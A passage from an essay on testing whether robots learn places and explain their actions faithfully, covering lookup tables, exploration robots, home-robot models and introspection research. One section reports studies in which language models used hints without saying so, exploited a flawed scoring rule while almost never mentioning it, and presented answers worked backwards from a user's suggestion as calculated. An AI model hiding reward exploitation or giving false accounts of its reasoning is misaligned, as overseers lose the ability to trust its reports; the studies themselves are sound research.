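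A table of apartments grows just as fast. Suppose apartments differ in only 100 yes-or-no details, such as whether a certain door is shut or a certain shelf holds a mug. That gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible apartments, and each further detail doubles the number. A computer that wrote a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to list them all. The robot also receives pictures rather than a list of details, and even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, versions. Most of them are noise that no apartment would produce, but even without those, the table would be far too large to build.

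This doesn't refute Block, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. One conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could build it. A defender of the definition might add that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without needing a table that grows so explosively. But she would then be judging the machine partly by how it works inside, and Block wanted to show that this is necessary. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects his conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

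For the examiner, the size of the table matters much more. She wants to know what mechanism is in the robot in front of her, and it can't be a table too large to build. If the robot copes with hundreds of details that its makers could not have foreseen, it must be working some things out for itself. But she can't rule out every machine of this type. Block suggests a hybrid with a fairly small table and some tricks for everything else, which could be like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which picked out words such as "father" and asked a stock question about them. A robot with stored routines for ordinary apartments and a few good evasions might get through one errand and a friendly chat.

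### No map, no knowledge of apartments, no knowledge at all

Someone who says that a robot learned an apartment from scratch may mean that the robot had no map of that apartment, knew nothing about apartments in general, or started with no knowledge at all.

A person who visits an apartment for the first time has no map of it, but she knows that doors lead to rooms, that kitchens have sinks and that people keep mugs near the kettle. She uses this general knowledge when she looks for a mug in the kitchen first. When she sees the mugs in the hall cupboard, she learns something about this apartment. Similarly, the fourth premise requires only that the robot arrive without a map and that what it later does and says depend on what it found.

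A robot that knew nothing about apartments would have to learn that walls block its way, that a door can open and that a mug is still in the cupboard after the cupboard shuts. If it passed the test, it would have shown an impressive ability to learn, and the examiner could be sure that its answers didn't come from knowledge of typical homes. But it wouldn't necessarily understand this apartment better than a robot that started with that knowledge. Someone who had lived only in tents might take longer to find her way around an apartment, but after a month she might know it as well as her neighbours know theirs. Ignorance of apartments is therefore a useful experimental control, but it shouldn't be required for a robot to show understanding.

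Every learner must start with some assumptions. Suppose the robot sees a mug on a shelf on Monday. That observation fits both the mug staying there and someone moving it every night. Unless the robot favours one possibility, it has no reason to look on the shelf on Tuesday. People who build a learning system give it such preferences through its learning rule and the form of its memory, even if they give it no facts. A claim that a robot started with no knowledge is therefore either false or an exaggeration of the fact that it started with very little. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that learning gives internal states their meaning, but his view doesn't require learning to start from nothing.

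### Places and objects from raw signals

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers (2005), in *Consciousness*, described how a robot could get from raw sensor readings to something like places and objects. The robot receives a stream of readings, *z*, and sends out motor signals, *u*. It has no direct access to its position, and it doesn't know the laws by which motor signals change its position and its position changes the readings. It does have control laws that turn readings into motor signals: *u* = *H*(*z*). One might keep the robot midway between two walls, for example. The robot follows a control law until some condition ends it, then selects another.

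In the hall of the apartment, the robot would follow a control law that keeps it in the middle until the walls ended at the living room. The point where it has to change control laws can serve as a place, because the robot can return there without coordinates by following the same law again. A list of such points and the control laws that connect them would be a simple map.

Objects are harder to get from the stream because there is so much of it. Kuipers calculates that a pair of colour cameras alone produces over 440 megabits per second. A ten-minute walk would produce about 33 gigabytes, far more than a robot could reason about symbol by symbol. His solution is a "tracker", which keeps a symbol tied to the part of the stream where a thing currently appears. When the robot walks past a mug, the tracker follows the mug's image as it moves and grows. The robot can then read the mug's colour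 from the stream through the tracker instead of searching its memory.

This works while the mug is in view, or only briefly hidden. To answer the question about the bedroom window, the robot also has to retain something after the stream has moved on, which Kuipers leaves to a general step that updates the robot's stored knowledge. His robot also needs some knowledge at the start, because something has to specify which features start a tracker and which criteria a thing must meet to count as a mug. Kuipers claimed that a robot with all this, and with a good enough match between its symbols and the world, would be conscious. But he also said that nobody could yet build one rich enough to compare with a person, so he offers a design for learning with very little prior knowledge and doesn't show that a robot has done so.

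### A robot that marked what was missing

The robots of the European research project CogX began with much more knowledge, but they could represent some of what they didn't know. Wyatt, Aydemir and colleagues, in *Self-Understanding & Self-Extension* (2010), call a goal of being in a certain state of knowledge an epistemic goal. One of their robots was Dora, which explored to fill gaps in its map. Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues, in *Home Alone*, report what happened when they took Dora to a real flat in Birmingham with a corridor, a kitchen and two bedrooms. An exploration went like this:

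1. A person led Dora along the corridor, into one bedroom and into the kitchen, leaving out the other bedroom. Dora scanned its surroundings with a laser and marked a place every metre along its path.
2. Dora added placeholders, which stand for places that might exist in directions it had not explored. It also recorded which rooms had no category yet.
3. It created a goal to explore each placeholder and a goal to categorise each room. It also created goals to revisit known places, with a lower priority.
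4. It ranked the goals, first by how often it had already tried them, then by priority, then by how much it could expect to learn for the distance. A placeholder that covered more free space promised more.
5. A planner worked out how to achieve the top goal, and Dora set off. When it reached the placeholder, it added the new place to its map, dropped the goal and ranked the remaining ones again.
6. If Dora had missed a doorway, its map joined two rooms into one. When it detected the doorway later, it withdrew that conclusion and divided the area.
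7. To categorise a room, Dora searched it for objects it could recognise. A kettle, for example, would indicate a kitchen.

Dora explored and categorised all the rooms in 18 of 21 runs. These runs took about 26 minutes on average, including the tour, and Dora travelled 104 metres. In all but three of them it had to recover from a problem. In the three failed runs it never explored the bedroom that the tour had left out, because it never created a placeholder there. Dora looked only for what it had marked as missing, so it could miss a whole room without its records showing a problem.

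Dora started each run without a map, and in that sense it created its map entirely from scratch, as Hawes and colleagues say. But they had given it object detectors trained in advance, a set of room categories and a rule that certain objects indicate certain rooms. Wyatt and colleagues note that Dora could not represent a new type of room. It could have mapped a photographer's darkroom, for example, but not formed the idea of a darkroom.

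Wyatt and colleagues' other robot, George, learned about objects on a table by asking a person. When it saw a colour it had no experience of, it asked what colour the object was. When it was unsure which known colour it was seeing, it asked about the most likely one, such as whether the object was blue. An examiner can look for similar differences in the apartment. If she asks about the bathroom and the robot has not looked into it, the robot should say so and try to go and look. If she shows it the bathroom on video first, it should no longer need to go. A robot that goes anyway may be visiting every room by routine, so its tour would be weak evidence that it was trying to learn.

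### Robots in homes they had not seen

Current robots start with far more than Dora did. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name, which the company Physical Intelligence trained and then tested in three real homes that were not in its training data. The model controlled two-armed robots on wheeled bases, which put dishes in the sink, things in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, in tasks that took two to five minutes. It had trained on about 400 hours of such robots working in about 100 other homes, but 97.6% of the examples in its first training phase came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web.

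In mock homes, the researchers also measured how much knowing the place in advance helps. Performance generally rose as they increased the number of training homes from 3 to 104. At 104, the model did about as well as one that had trained on data from the test homes. This result offers little encouragement for the fourth premise, because if prior experience of a home barely improves a robot's performance there, the tasks probably require very little knowledge of that home. A robot that can see both the plate and the sink doesn't need to have learned where they are. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs more memory for tasks such as moving between rooms or remembering where things are stored, which the apartment test requires.

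Later models have gone further. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that tried to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of this task. With only the instruction, it completed part of the task after some false starts. When a person talked it through each step, its success rate rose from 5% to 95%, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The same model folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no folding data, with a success rate of 80% according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included*. The trial in 30 homes used Figure's Helix 2.5. The table compares the results.

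| Model | Task | What its robot data lacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Put a named object away | The rooms and that kind of object | 94% |
| π0.7 | Fold T-shirts | Folding by that type of robot | 80% |
| π0.7 | Use an air fryer | Demonstrations of the task | 5% alone, 95% with guidance |
| Helix 2.5 | Tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed | The 30 homes | 56% |

The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the tasks and the criteria for success differ. The 94% for π0.5 comes from mock rooms, and Figure counted a trial as successful only if the robot completed the whole task. All the figures come from the companies, and Exame points out that outsiders have no widely accepted benchmark for checking such claims.

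Block's chess player is a useful comparison for the air fryer because when a person supplies every step, part of the intelligence on display is hers. The robot still has to connect "pull out the basket" with the right object and movement, but the person knows what to do next. Physical Intelligence later used the coaching to train the model to produce the steps itself. The robot could then do the task without a coach, but it had learned through another round of training, not by exploring a kitchen.

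### Games without instructions

Some researchers try to make prior knowledge less useful by inventing the whole environment. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score at launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. The original version reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

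On 3 September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the record of the game available to the model when it chooses a move. Both scores came out on the same day, so the gap between them is not progress over time.

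An examiner has to decide whether such software belongs to the robot. Suppose the robot's maker adds a program that decides which observations to keep in a notebook. If the notebook is blank when the robot enters the apartment, everything in it about the apartment came from the visit, and the robot with its notebook has learned the apartment. Dora's map was also a separate part of a larger system. The examiner should credit the learning to the whole system, not to the language model inside it. She should also check that the notebook started out blank, without even general notes on how apartments of this type usually work.

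### How training blurs what is new

A place can be missing from the training data while almost everything in it is familiar. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports that the model's success rate with new kinds of object fell from 94% to 74% when the researchers left out the web data. The robot had not handled these objects before, but the web data probably included pictures or descriptions of similar ones. Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 shows the effect of earlier training even more clearly. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that the comparison model did far worse and had not trained on Figure's data about human behaviour. The homes were equally new to both models, so the difference came from what Helix 2.5 had learned elsewhere.

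Even developers may not know everything their model was trained on. Researchers at Physical Intelligence searched at length for the source of π0.7's knowledge of air fryers. They found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer in a home, and some related data from a public collection. They suspected that the model had also learned about air fryers from the web. The two episodes looked quite different from what the robot did with the sweet potato, so the model had not simply replayed them. But the training data did include parts of a task the model had supposedly never seen, and the search could not rule out others.

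The examiner can't make a pretrained robot forget what it has learned, but she can test it on facts that its training data couldn't contain. The most direct way is to furnish a private apartment after the robot's training has ended, keep pictures of it off the internet and place the mugs by rolling dice. The robot then can't arrive with a stored map of the place. She can use the apartment only once, because the robot's cameras may send everything they record back to its maker. It would also be better if someone other than the maker chose the site, since a company that picks its own test homes may unintentionally favour easy ones.

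A private apartment still has mugs and doors, which the robot already knows about. Invented objects make this knowledge less useful. For example, a carpenter could build a wooden box that opens only when someone tilts it to the left, and the examiner could put the mug inside. Renaming an ordinary box would not be enough, because the robot would recognise it. Handling the object must be the only way to find out how it works. Later, the examiner asks the robot how to open the box and puts a second one in another room. A robot that learned from the first box should open the second without repeating all its failed attempts.

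An examiner can also change how familiar things behave. Zhu and colleagues varied the weights of objects in their simulated houses, and an examiner can do something similar in a real apartment by hiding lead in a small cushion or wiring the hall switch to the bedroom lamp. In a simulation, she could also reduce gravity or make a door work in only one direction. Everything would look normal, so a robot relying on its training would make a predictable mistake the first time. If it then braces its arm before lifting the cushion again, and uses the hall switch when someone asks for light in the bedroom, it has learned two facts that were true only in this apartment.

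## Whether the robot's explanations are true

The robot has put the mug on the desk, and the examiner asks why it went into the kitchen. It says it was looking for a mug and had seen some there. This answer is plausible but might be false. The robot might have gone to the kitchen because its training trips usually ended in a kitchen, or because the examiner glanced at the kitchen door when she gave it the task.

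An explanation is plausible if it gives a reason that would make sense of the action, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the action. An explanation that sounds odd, such as "I went in because the floor looked like the floors I trained on", might still be faithful. An examiner can judge whether an explanation is plausible by listening to it, but she needs other evidence to find out whether it is faithful.

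The fifth premise, Report, also requires the explanation to come from the states that drive the robot's actions. The side module on the laser robot, which watched the robot and guessed what it was trying to do, might sometimes guess right, but its explanation would then be faithful only by luck. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set a similar condition for introspection. A model's report about itself counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

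Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that a social robot's explanations must represent how it actually operates. If a robot drops a mug, its gripper may have slipped, or it may have let go because it wrongly believed that someone had told it to. These faults need different repairs, so a plausible but false explanation could lead someone to make the wrong one.

### A program that read its own record

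Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described SHRDLU, a program that could explain its actions truthfully. It controlled a simulated arm, shown on a screen with a table, a box and some toy blocks and pyramids. A person typed instructions and questions in English, and SHRDLU moved the blocks and typed replies.

In one exchange, the person asked SHRDLU to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. SHRDLU chose a green cube and moved a green pyramid off one of the red blocks, a small cube. Later the person asked why it had picked up the pyramid, and kept asking why after each reply. SHRDLU gave five reasons in turn: to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to stack up the three blocks, and because the person had asked it to.

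Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explained where these answers came from. SHRDLU carried out an instruction by setting up a goal, which called a procedure, which might set up further goals. To clear off an object, for example, it checked whether anything was on top, got rid of whatever it found and checked again. In this case, the chain from the instruction to the movement was:

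1. Stack up the three blocks.
2. Put the red cube on the large green cube.
3. Clear off the red cube.
4. Get rid of the green pyramid.
5. Pick up the green pyramid.

SHRDLU kept parts of this chain in memory. When someone asked why it had done something, it looked up the goal one line above and put it into English. When someone asked how, it looked at the goals directly below.

SHRDLU's answers were faithful by construction, because the goals it reported were the ones that had called its procedures. If nothing had been standing on the red cube, it would have had no pyramid to get rid of, so it would not have moved one or given that reason. It could also reject a false assumption. When the person asked why it had dropped a certain block, it found no such event in its memory and replied that it could not explain something that had not happened.

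SHRDLU had much less information about its own abilities. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example and it had no way to examine its own procedures. When the person told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. Its reports covered its actions and the goals they served, but not how its procedures worked.

SHRDLU would also have been a poor candidate for the rest of the apartment test. Its world was a simulation, and it had data on the size, shape, colour and position of every object from the start, so it never had to find anything out by looking. It therefore shows that a machine can meet the Report premise without meeting the Learning premise.

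### When a programmer writes GOAL

One might object that SHRDLU reported goals only because its programmer had chosen that word. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who uses such a name assumes what they are supposed to show, and is often the person most misled by it. McDermott suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether one could still convince anyone that the program did some part of understanding.

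We can try this on SHRDLU's code. Winograd wrote much of it in PLANNER, a programming language that uses the word GOAL constantly. To find a red cube that supports a pyramid, the program runs the line (GOAL (IS ?X1 BLOCK)), which searches its database for something listed as a block. If we replaced GOAL with G0034, nobody would think that the program wants anything.

The entry for clearing off the red cube, by contrast, specifies a situation in which nothing is on the cube, starts actions that clear it, and stops when a check shows that it is clear. Someone who knew the entry only as G0034 could work this out from what it does. It therefore meets the definition of a goal used here, at least in a very simple form, whatever Winograd called it. McDermott's test also applies to what a robot says. If a programmer has written "I want" into a robot's replies, an examiner has to find out what, if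 anything, in the robot those words refer to.

### Robots that answer from their records

Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, used a robot's logs to answer questions about its past. Their CoBot robots ran errands in an office building and recorded their positions and tasks. Engineers normally use such logs to find faults, but Perera and Veloso programmed the robots to turn a question into a search of the log, such as finding the shortest time for a certain type of task.

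They also wanted people to be able to check the answers. When someone asks about its shortest task, CoBot says that it took 42 seconds and that it left office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. Anyone can subtract the times, and someone who was in the corridor can say whether the robot came past. Another printed example gives 14 tasks, a total of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50 seconds, but 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5. Two digits were probably swapped, and a reader can notice the mismatch only because the answer includes the total and the number of tasks.

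However, Perera and Veloso tested the system with 133 questions about time and distance. CoBot's log of positions and times could show that it had gone down a certain corridor, but not why it chose that corridor.

*Planning and Explanations with a Learned Spatial Model* (Epstein and Korpan, 2019) describes SemaFORR, a robot navigator that answers this kind of question. After each trip through a building, SemaFORR updates its model of the building's open areas, doors, hallways and useful routes. It chooses many of its moves by a vote among small procedures called Advisors, each with its own reason for preferring some moves. Each Advisor scores the possible moves from 0 to 10, and the robot makes the move with the highest total. An Advisor called Greedy gives higher scores to moves that bring the robot close to its target, while one called Explorer gives higher scores to moves toward places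 the robot has not yet been on that trip.

To explain a move, SemaFORR finds the Advisors that strongly supported or opposed it and puts their reasons into a sentence. In one example, the robot says that although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has been, it decided to move forward a lot because it really wants to get close to the target. The first reason comes from Explorer, which opposed the move, and the second from Greedy, which supported it. If someone asks what the robot would do from a different position, the program recomputes the decision for that position and explains the result.

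In a simulation of a large office floor in Manhattan, the robot reached 93.9% of its targets with the learned model and 89.4% without it. So the model affected how well the robot navigated and also supplied words for its explanations. However, the simulator gave the robot its exact position, and Epstein and Korpan did not ask people to judge the explanations.

Even a system like this can mislead people about how much a reason mattered. SemaFORR measures an Advisor's support for a move by taking its score for that move, subtracting its average score for all the moves, and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores vary. The robot mentions that support if the result is above 0.75. Suppose an Advisor scores three moves 9, 4 and 5. Its average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so its support for the first move is 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4. An Advisor that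 scored the moves 5.1, 5.0 and 5.0 would also get about 1.4, but it would add only a tenth of a point to the first move's lead, so the robot might greatly exaggerate a real influence on its decision.

SemaFORR can also comment on the actions of a robot that runs on a different controller. Its comments would use the same phrases, including "I decided to", but they would be guesses based on observing the robot. An examiner could not tell from the wording alone whether an explanation was such a guess.

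### What people like to hear

Users may prefer explanations for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about surprising robot behaviour in a kitchen. In one scenario, a person asks the robot to load the dirty cups into the dishwasher, and the robot walks past the cups to open the dishwasher first because it can't open the door with its hands full. Participants rated the usefulness of explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Those that mentioned such key circumstances averaged 4.38, while those that gave only the overall goal averaged 1.59.

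The participants saw a still picture and read descriptions, so no robot had made the decisions they were judging. Their ratings can help designers choose what to include in an explanation, but can't show whether a robot's explanation is faithful. A robot trained to get high ratings might learn to give explanations that people like but that are often wrong.

An explanation can leave things out and still be faithful. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes a program that explains an agent's choice from a tree of its goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office, so the agent couldn't use her coffee machine. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's,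 the program gives only the two parts that bear on this choice: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. In an experiment, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred these shorter answers. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none. An examiner can therefore accept a short answer if she can ask about what it leaves out.

### People who explain choices they didn't make

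People have no log of their own decisions, and their explanations can be wrong without their noticing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a stall in a shop where 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The share of people choosing each pair rose from left to right, from 12% to 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked about it directly.

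In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, some of which could bring a certain answer to mind later. For example, some students learned "ocean" and "moon" and then had to name a detergent, the expected answer being Tide. Such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students hardly ever mentioned the words when they explained their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, for example, or that their mothers used it.

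Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a likely cause rather than observing the actual one. They pointed out that outsiders who only heard about a situation tended to suggest the same causes as the people in it. If they are right, people are sometimes in the same position as the laser robot's side module.

The stockings are a slightly less clear case. People may have inspected them from left to right and really felt that the last pair was softer. If so, "it felt softer" was a true part of the explanation, though they didn't know why it had felt that way.

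Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found more striking errors in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed immediately in 13% of the switched trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers included people who said later that they had suspected something.

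Most people therefore gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, whereas SHRDLU had refused to explain an event that hadn't happened. Some praised a feature, such as earrings, that appeared only in the picture they were holding. The researchers found no clear difference between these explanations and those for real choices in how emotional, detailed or certain they were, so an examiner can't expect a false explanation to sound hesitant.

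People can do better with help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some of the choices an interviewer first guided people through a careful description of how they had chosen. For those choices, people detected 80% of the switches. They evidently had some information about their decisions that they did not use when someone simply asked for their reasons.

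### Is the test too strict?

If people fail in these ways, it seems unfair to require a robot to explain itself perfectly. A false explanation also doesn't show that the speaker had no goals. The shoppers were trying to pick the best stockings even though they were wrong about what had influenced them. Similarly, a robot can have a goal that causes its behaviour and beliefs that guide it, and still explain itself badly. Its bad explanations would count against Report but not against Cause or Belief.

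However, the examiner shouldn't credit a robot with an ability it lacks just because people often lack it too. If the robot's explanations are as unreliable as those of the people with the photographs, she should trust them no more than she would trust those people on the same subject. She also has less reason to be lenient with a robot, because engineers can give it a log.

She could set a reasonable standard by separating the robot's reports of its goals and information from its explanations of less obvious influences on its choices. People who go to the kitchen for a mug can usually say correctly that they wanted a mug and thought there was one in the kitchen, but they may be wrong about why they took the mug on the right. The experiments concern influences of this second kind, and the researchers chose situations in which people were likely to miss them. The apartment test mainly needs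 the robot to report its goal and the information it used to pursue it. The robot fails the premise if it can't do that reliably, but it could be unaware that it favours doors on the right and still explain itself about as well as people do.

The robot's explanations should also be better than an onlooker's. The examiner can show a video of the trip to someone who has no access to the robot's internal workings and ask that person to explain the robot's actions. If the person's explanations are as good as the robot's, the robot may just be making the same sensible guesses.

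### Language models that leave out the reason

Many robots now get their words from a language model trained on many explanations written by people. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* warns that a model without access to the robot's logs and decisions may make up its answers. For example, it could give a plausible explanation of a trip to the kitchen without any information about that trip.

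Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but unlike SHRDLU's record, this reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, it had probably used the hint. The researchers then checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models have since had successors, so the percentages may be out of date, but the method works for any model.

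Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it did not mention the hint than when it did, which suggests that the models were not leaving the hint out to keep their reasoning short. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks in which a flaw in the scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

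These experiments show that the written reasoning left out an important cause of the model's answer. The model might still have worked through some of the steps it wrote down, as well as using the hint. To find out whether it did, researchers have to look at the computation itself.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, and another calculates its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The explanation is plausible, since that method also gives 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

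The model probably learned to add by practising on sums in its training text, and to explain addition from people's explanations of it. Nothing forced its explanations to match the method it uses. A robot might likewise learn to find mugs from recordings of robots, and to talk about finding mugs from what people have written.

In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues found that it worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, but its written reasoning presented 0.8 as a calculated value that led to the answer.

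Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, say that when a black-box model produces a robot's behaviour, the reasons for that behaviour are inaccessible. The work on addition suggests that this is too pessimistic, since researchers recovered some of the reasons behind a model's answers. But they did so by tracing the network rather than asking the model, and they reported satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

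### Reports that depend on an internal state

Language models can sometimes describe what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or holidays. The researchers gave each feature of the options a random weight, so natural light might count for a lot and quiet surroundings for very little. They showed the models choices that fitted the weights but didn't tell them the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how much each feature mattered to them, the answers matched the weights fairly well.

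The models could not have got these answers from general knowledge about flats, because the weights were random. Training the models to report their weights also made their reports more accurate, including for choices the training had not covered.

The result supports Report, but the same training might have changed the models' choices and, separately, what they say about those choices. The reports would then be accurate without coming from the states that produced the choices. An examiner could test for this by changing the weights inside the model and checking whether the report changes too.

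In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey came closer to such a test. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model, and added that pattern while the model was doing something else. He then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the most effective strength and place of injection, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never claimed to notice an injected thought in control trials, where there was none. The model sometimes reported the thought before writing anything related to it, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words.

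Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the photographs. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to say this. The model usually called it an accident. When he repeated the test after injecting the idea of bread into the model's activity at an earlier point, the model tended to accept the word as its own and confidently invented a reason for it, though it hadn't written the word. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal activity, and not just on whether the word suited the sentence.

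Comsa and Shanahan's condition fits these mixed results because it applies to individual reports. They thought a model that described writing a poem, and said it had read the poem aloud, was probably imitating what human poets say. But a model might correctly infer from its own erratic writing that its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high. They counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting had affected the writing, which had in turn affected the report.

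Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that anyone who read the text could make the same inference. They proposed that introspection should give a system more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same or less computing. Comsa and Shanahan's condition may be too weak for the apartment test. A robot that watched a video of its own trip and correctly guessed its goal would meet the condition, because the goal caused the trip and the trip caused the report. The Report premise needs a more direct link between the goal and the report, which is another reason to compare the robot with an onlooker.

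### Robots that write a plan first

If a robot states its plan before it moves, it can't be inventing the plan afterwards. Michał Zawalski and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to do this in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before acting, their model writes out the task, a plan, the current step, the direction to move in, and where it sees the gripper and the objects. On difficult tasks with new objects, scenes or instructions, its success rate was 28 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, a similar model that did not write anything first. People could also correct the robot by changing its written reasoning.

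The higher success rate does not establish that the robot follows its plans. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that robots trained to write out their reasoning kept much of the benefit even when they acted without writing it first. Learning to produce the text had apparently improved the model's internal representations of the scene. Attending to the text also helped, so the plan may influence the robot's actions but matter less than it appears to.

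Zawalski and colleagues had recordings of people controlling the arm but no record of what those people had been thinking, so they used other AI models to write suitable reasoning for the recordings. The robot therefore learned to state reasons that came from those models rather than from the people controlling the arm. After training, such reasons may well guide the robot, but the examiner can't assume they do just because the text comes before the movement.

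In *Do What You Say*, Yilin Wu and colleagues (2025) studied robots that write a correct plan and then do something else. A robot might write that it will pick up the mug but then reach for the bowl. The researchers call this a lack of faithfulness and found that it happened especially when the scene differed from those in training. To reduce such errors, their system has the robot propose several movements, simulates the result of each, and uses a model that understands images and text to choose the movement whose result best matches the written plan. This improved performance by up to 15% on tasks that combined familiar actions in new ways.

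The system also makes the plan help decide which movement the robot makes, so a change in the plan can change the action. Before, the robot might have ignored the plan. Engineers can therefore make an explanation more faithful either by making it describe what the robot would have done anyway or by making the robot act on it. But the plan still doesn't include the robot's reason for writing it. If the examiner's glance at the kitchen door made the robot write "go to the kitchen", the robot could follow that plan perfectly without mentioning the glance.

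### Changing the reason and changing the cause

To test an explanation, an examiner can change whatever the robot gave as its reason and see whether its action changes. She can then change something that affects its action and see whether its explanation changes.

Suppose the robot has seen mugs in the kitchen and the study. Asked for a mug, it goes to the kitchen and says it went there because the kitchen was nearer. A tester can ask what it would have done if the study had been nearer, which gives her a prediction to check. She starts the robot next to the study and asks for a mug again. If it still goes to the kitchen, distance was probably not the reason. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* reports a survey of 100 people who rated questions about what a robot would do in hypothetical situations among the most important. They gave questions about why it did something the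 second-lowest rating.

If the robot writes a plan first, she can also edit it before the robot moves, for example by replacing "kitchen" with "study". The robot is using the plan if it then goes to the study, but if it goes to the kitchen, it either isn't using the plan or has looked again and corrected it. She can tell which by checking whether it rewrites the plan on the way.

To test for causes that the robot leaves out, she does what Chen and colleagues did with their hints. She sends the robot off from its original starting point 40 times, glancing at the kitchen door in 20 runs and looking at the floor in the other 20. Suppose it goes to the kitchen in 19 of the runs with the glance and 8 of those without. The glance then made the difference in about 11 runs. If the robot mentions the glance in only 3 of its explanations, it has acknowledged the influence in at most 3 of those 11 runs,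 or 27%. In the others it may have said "because it was nearer", but that was equally true in all 40 runs, so it can't explain why the robot went to the kitchen more often when she glanced at the door.

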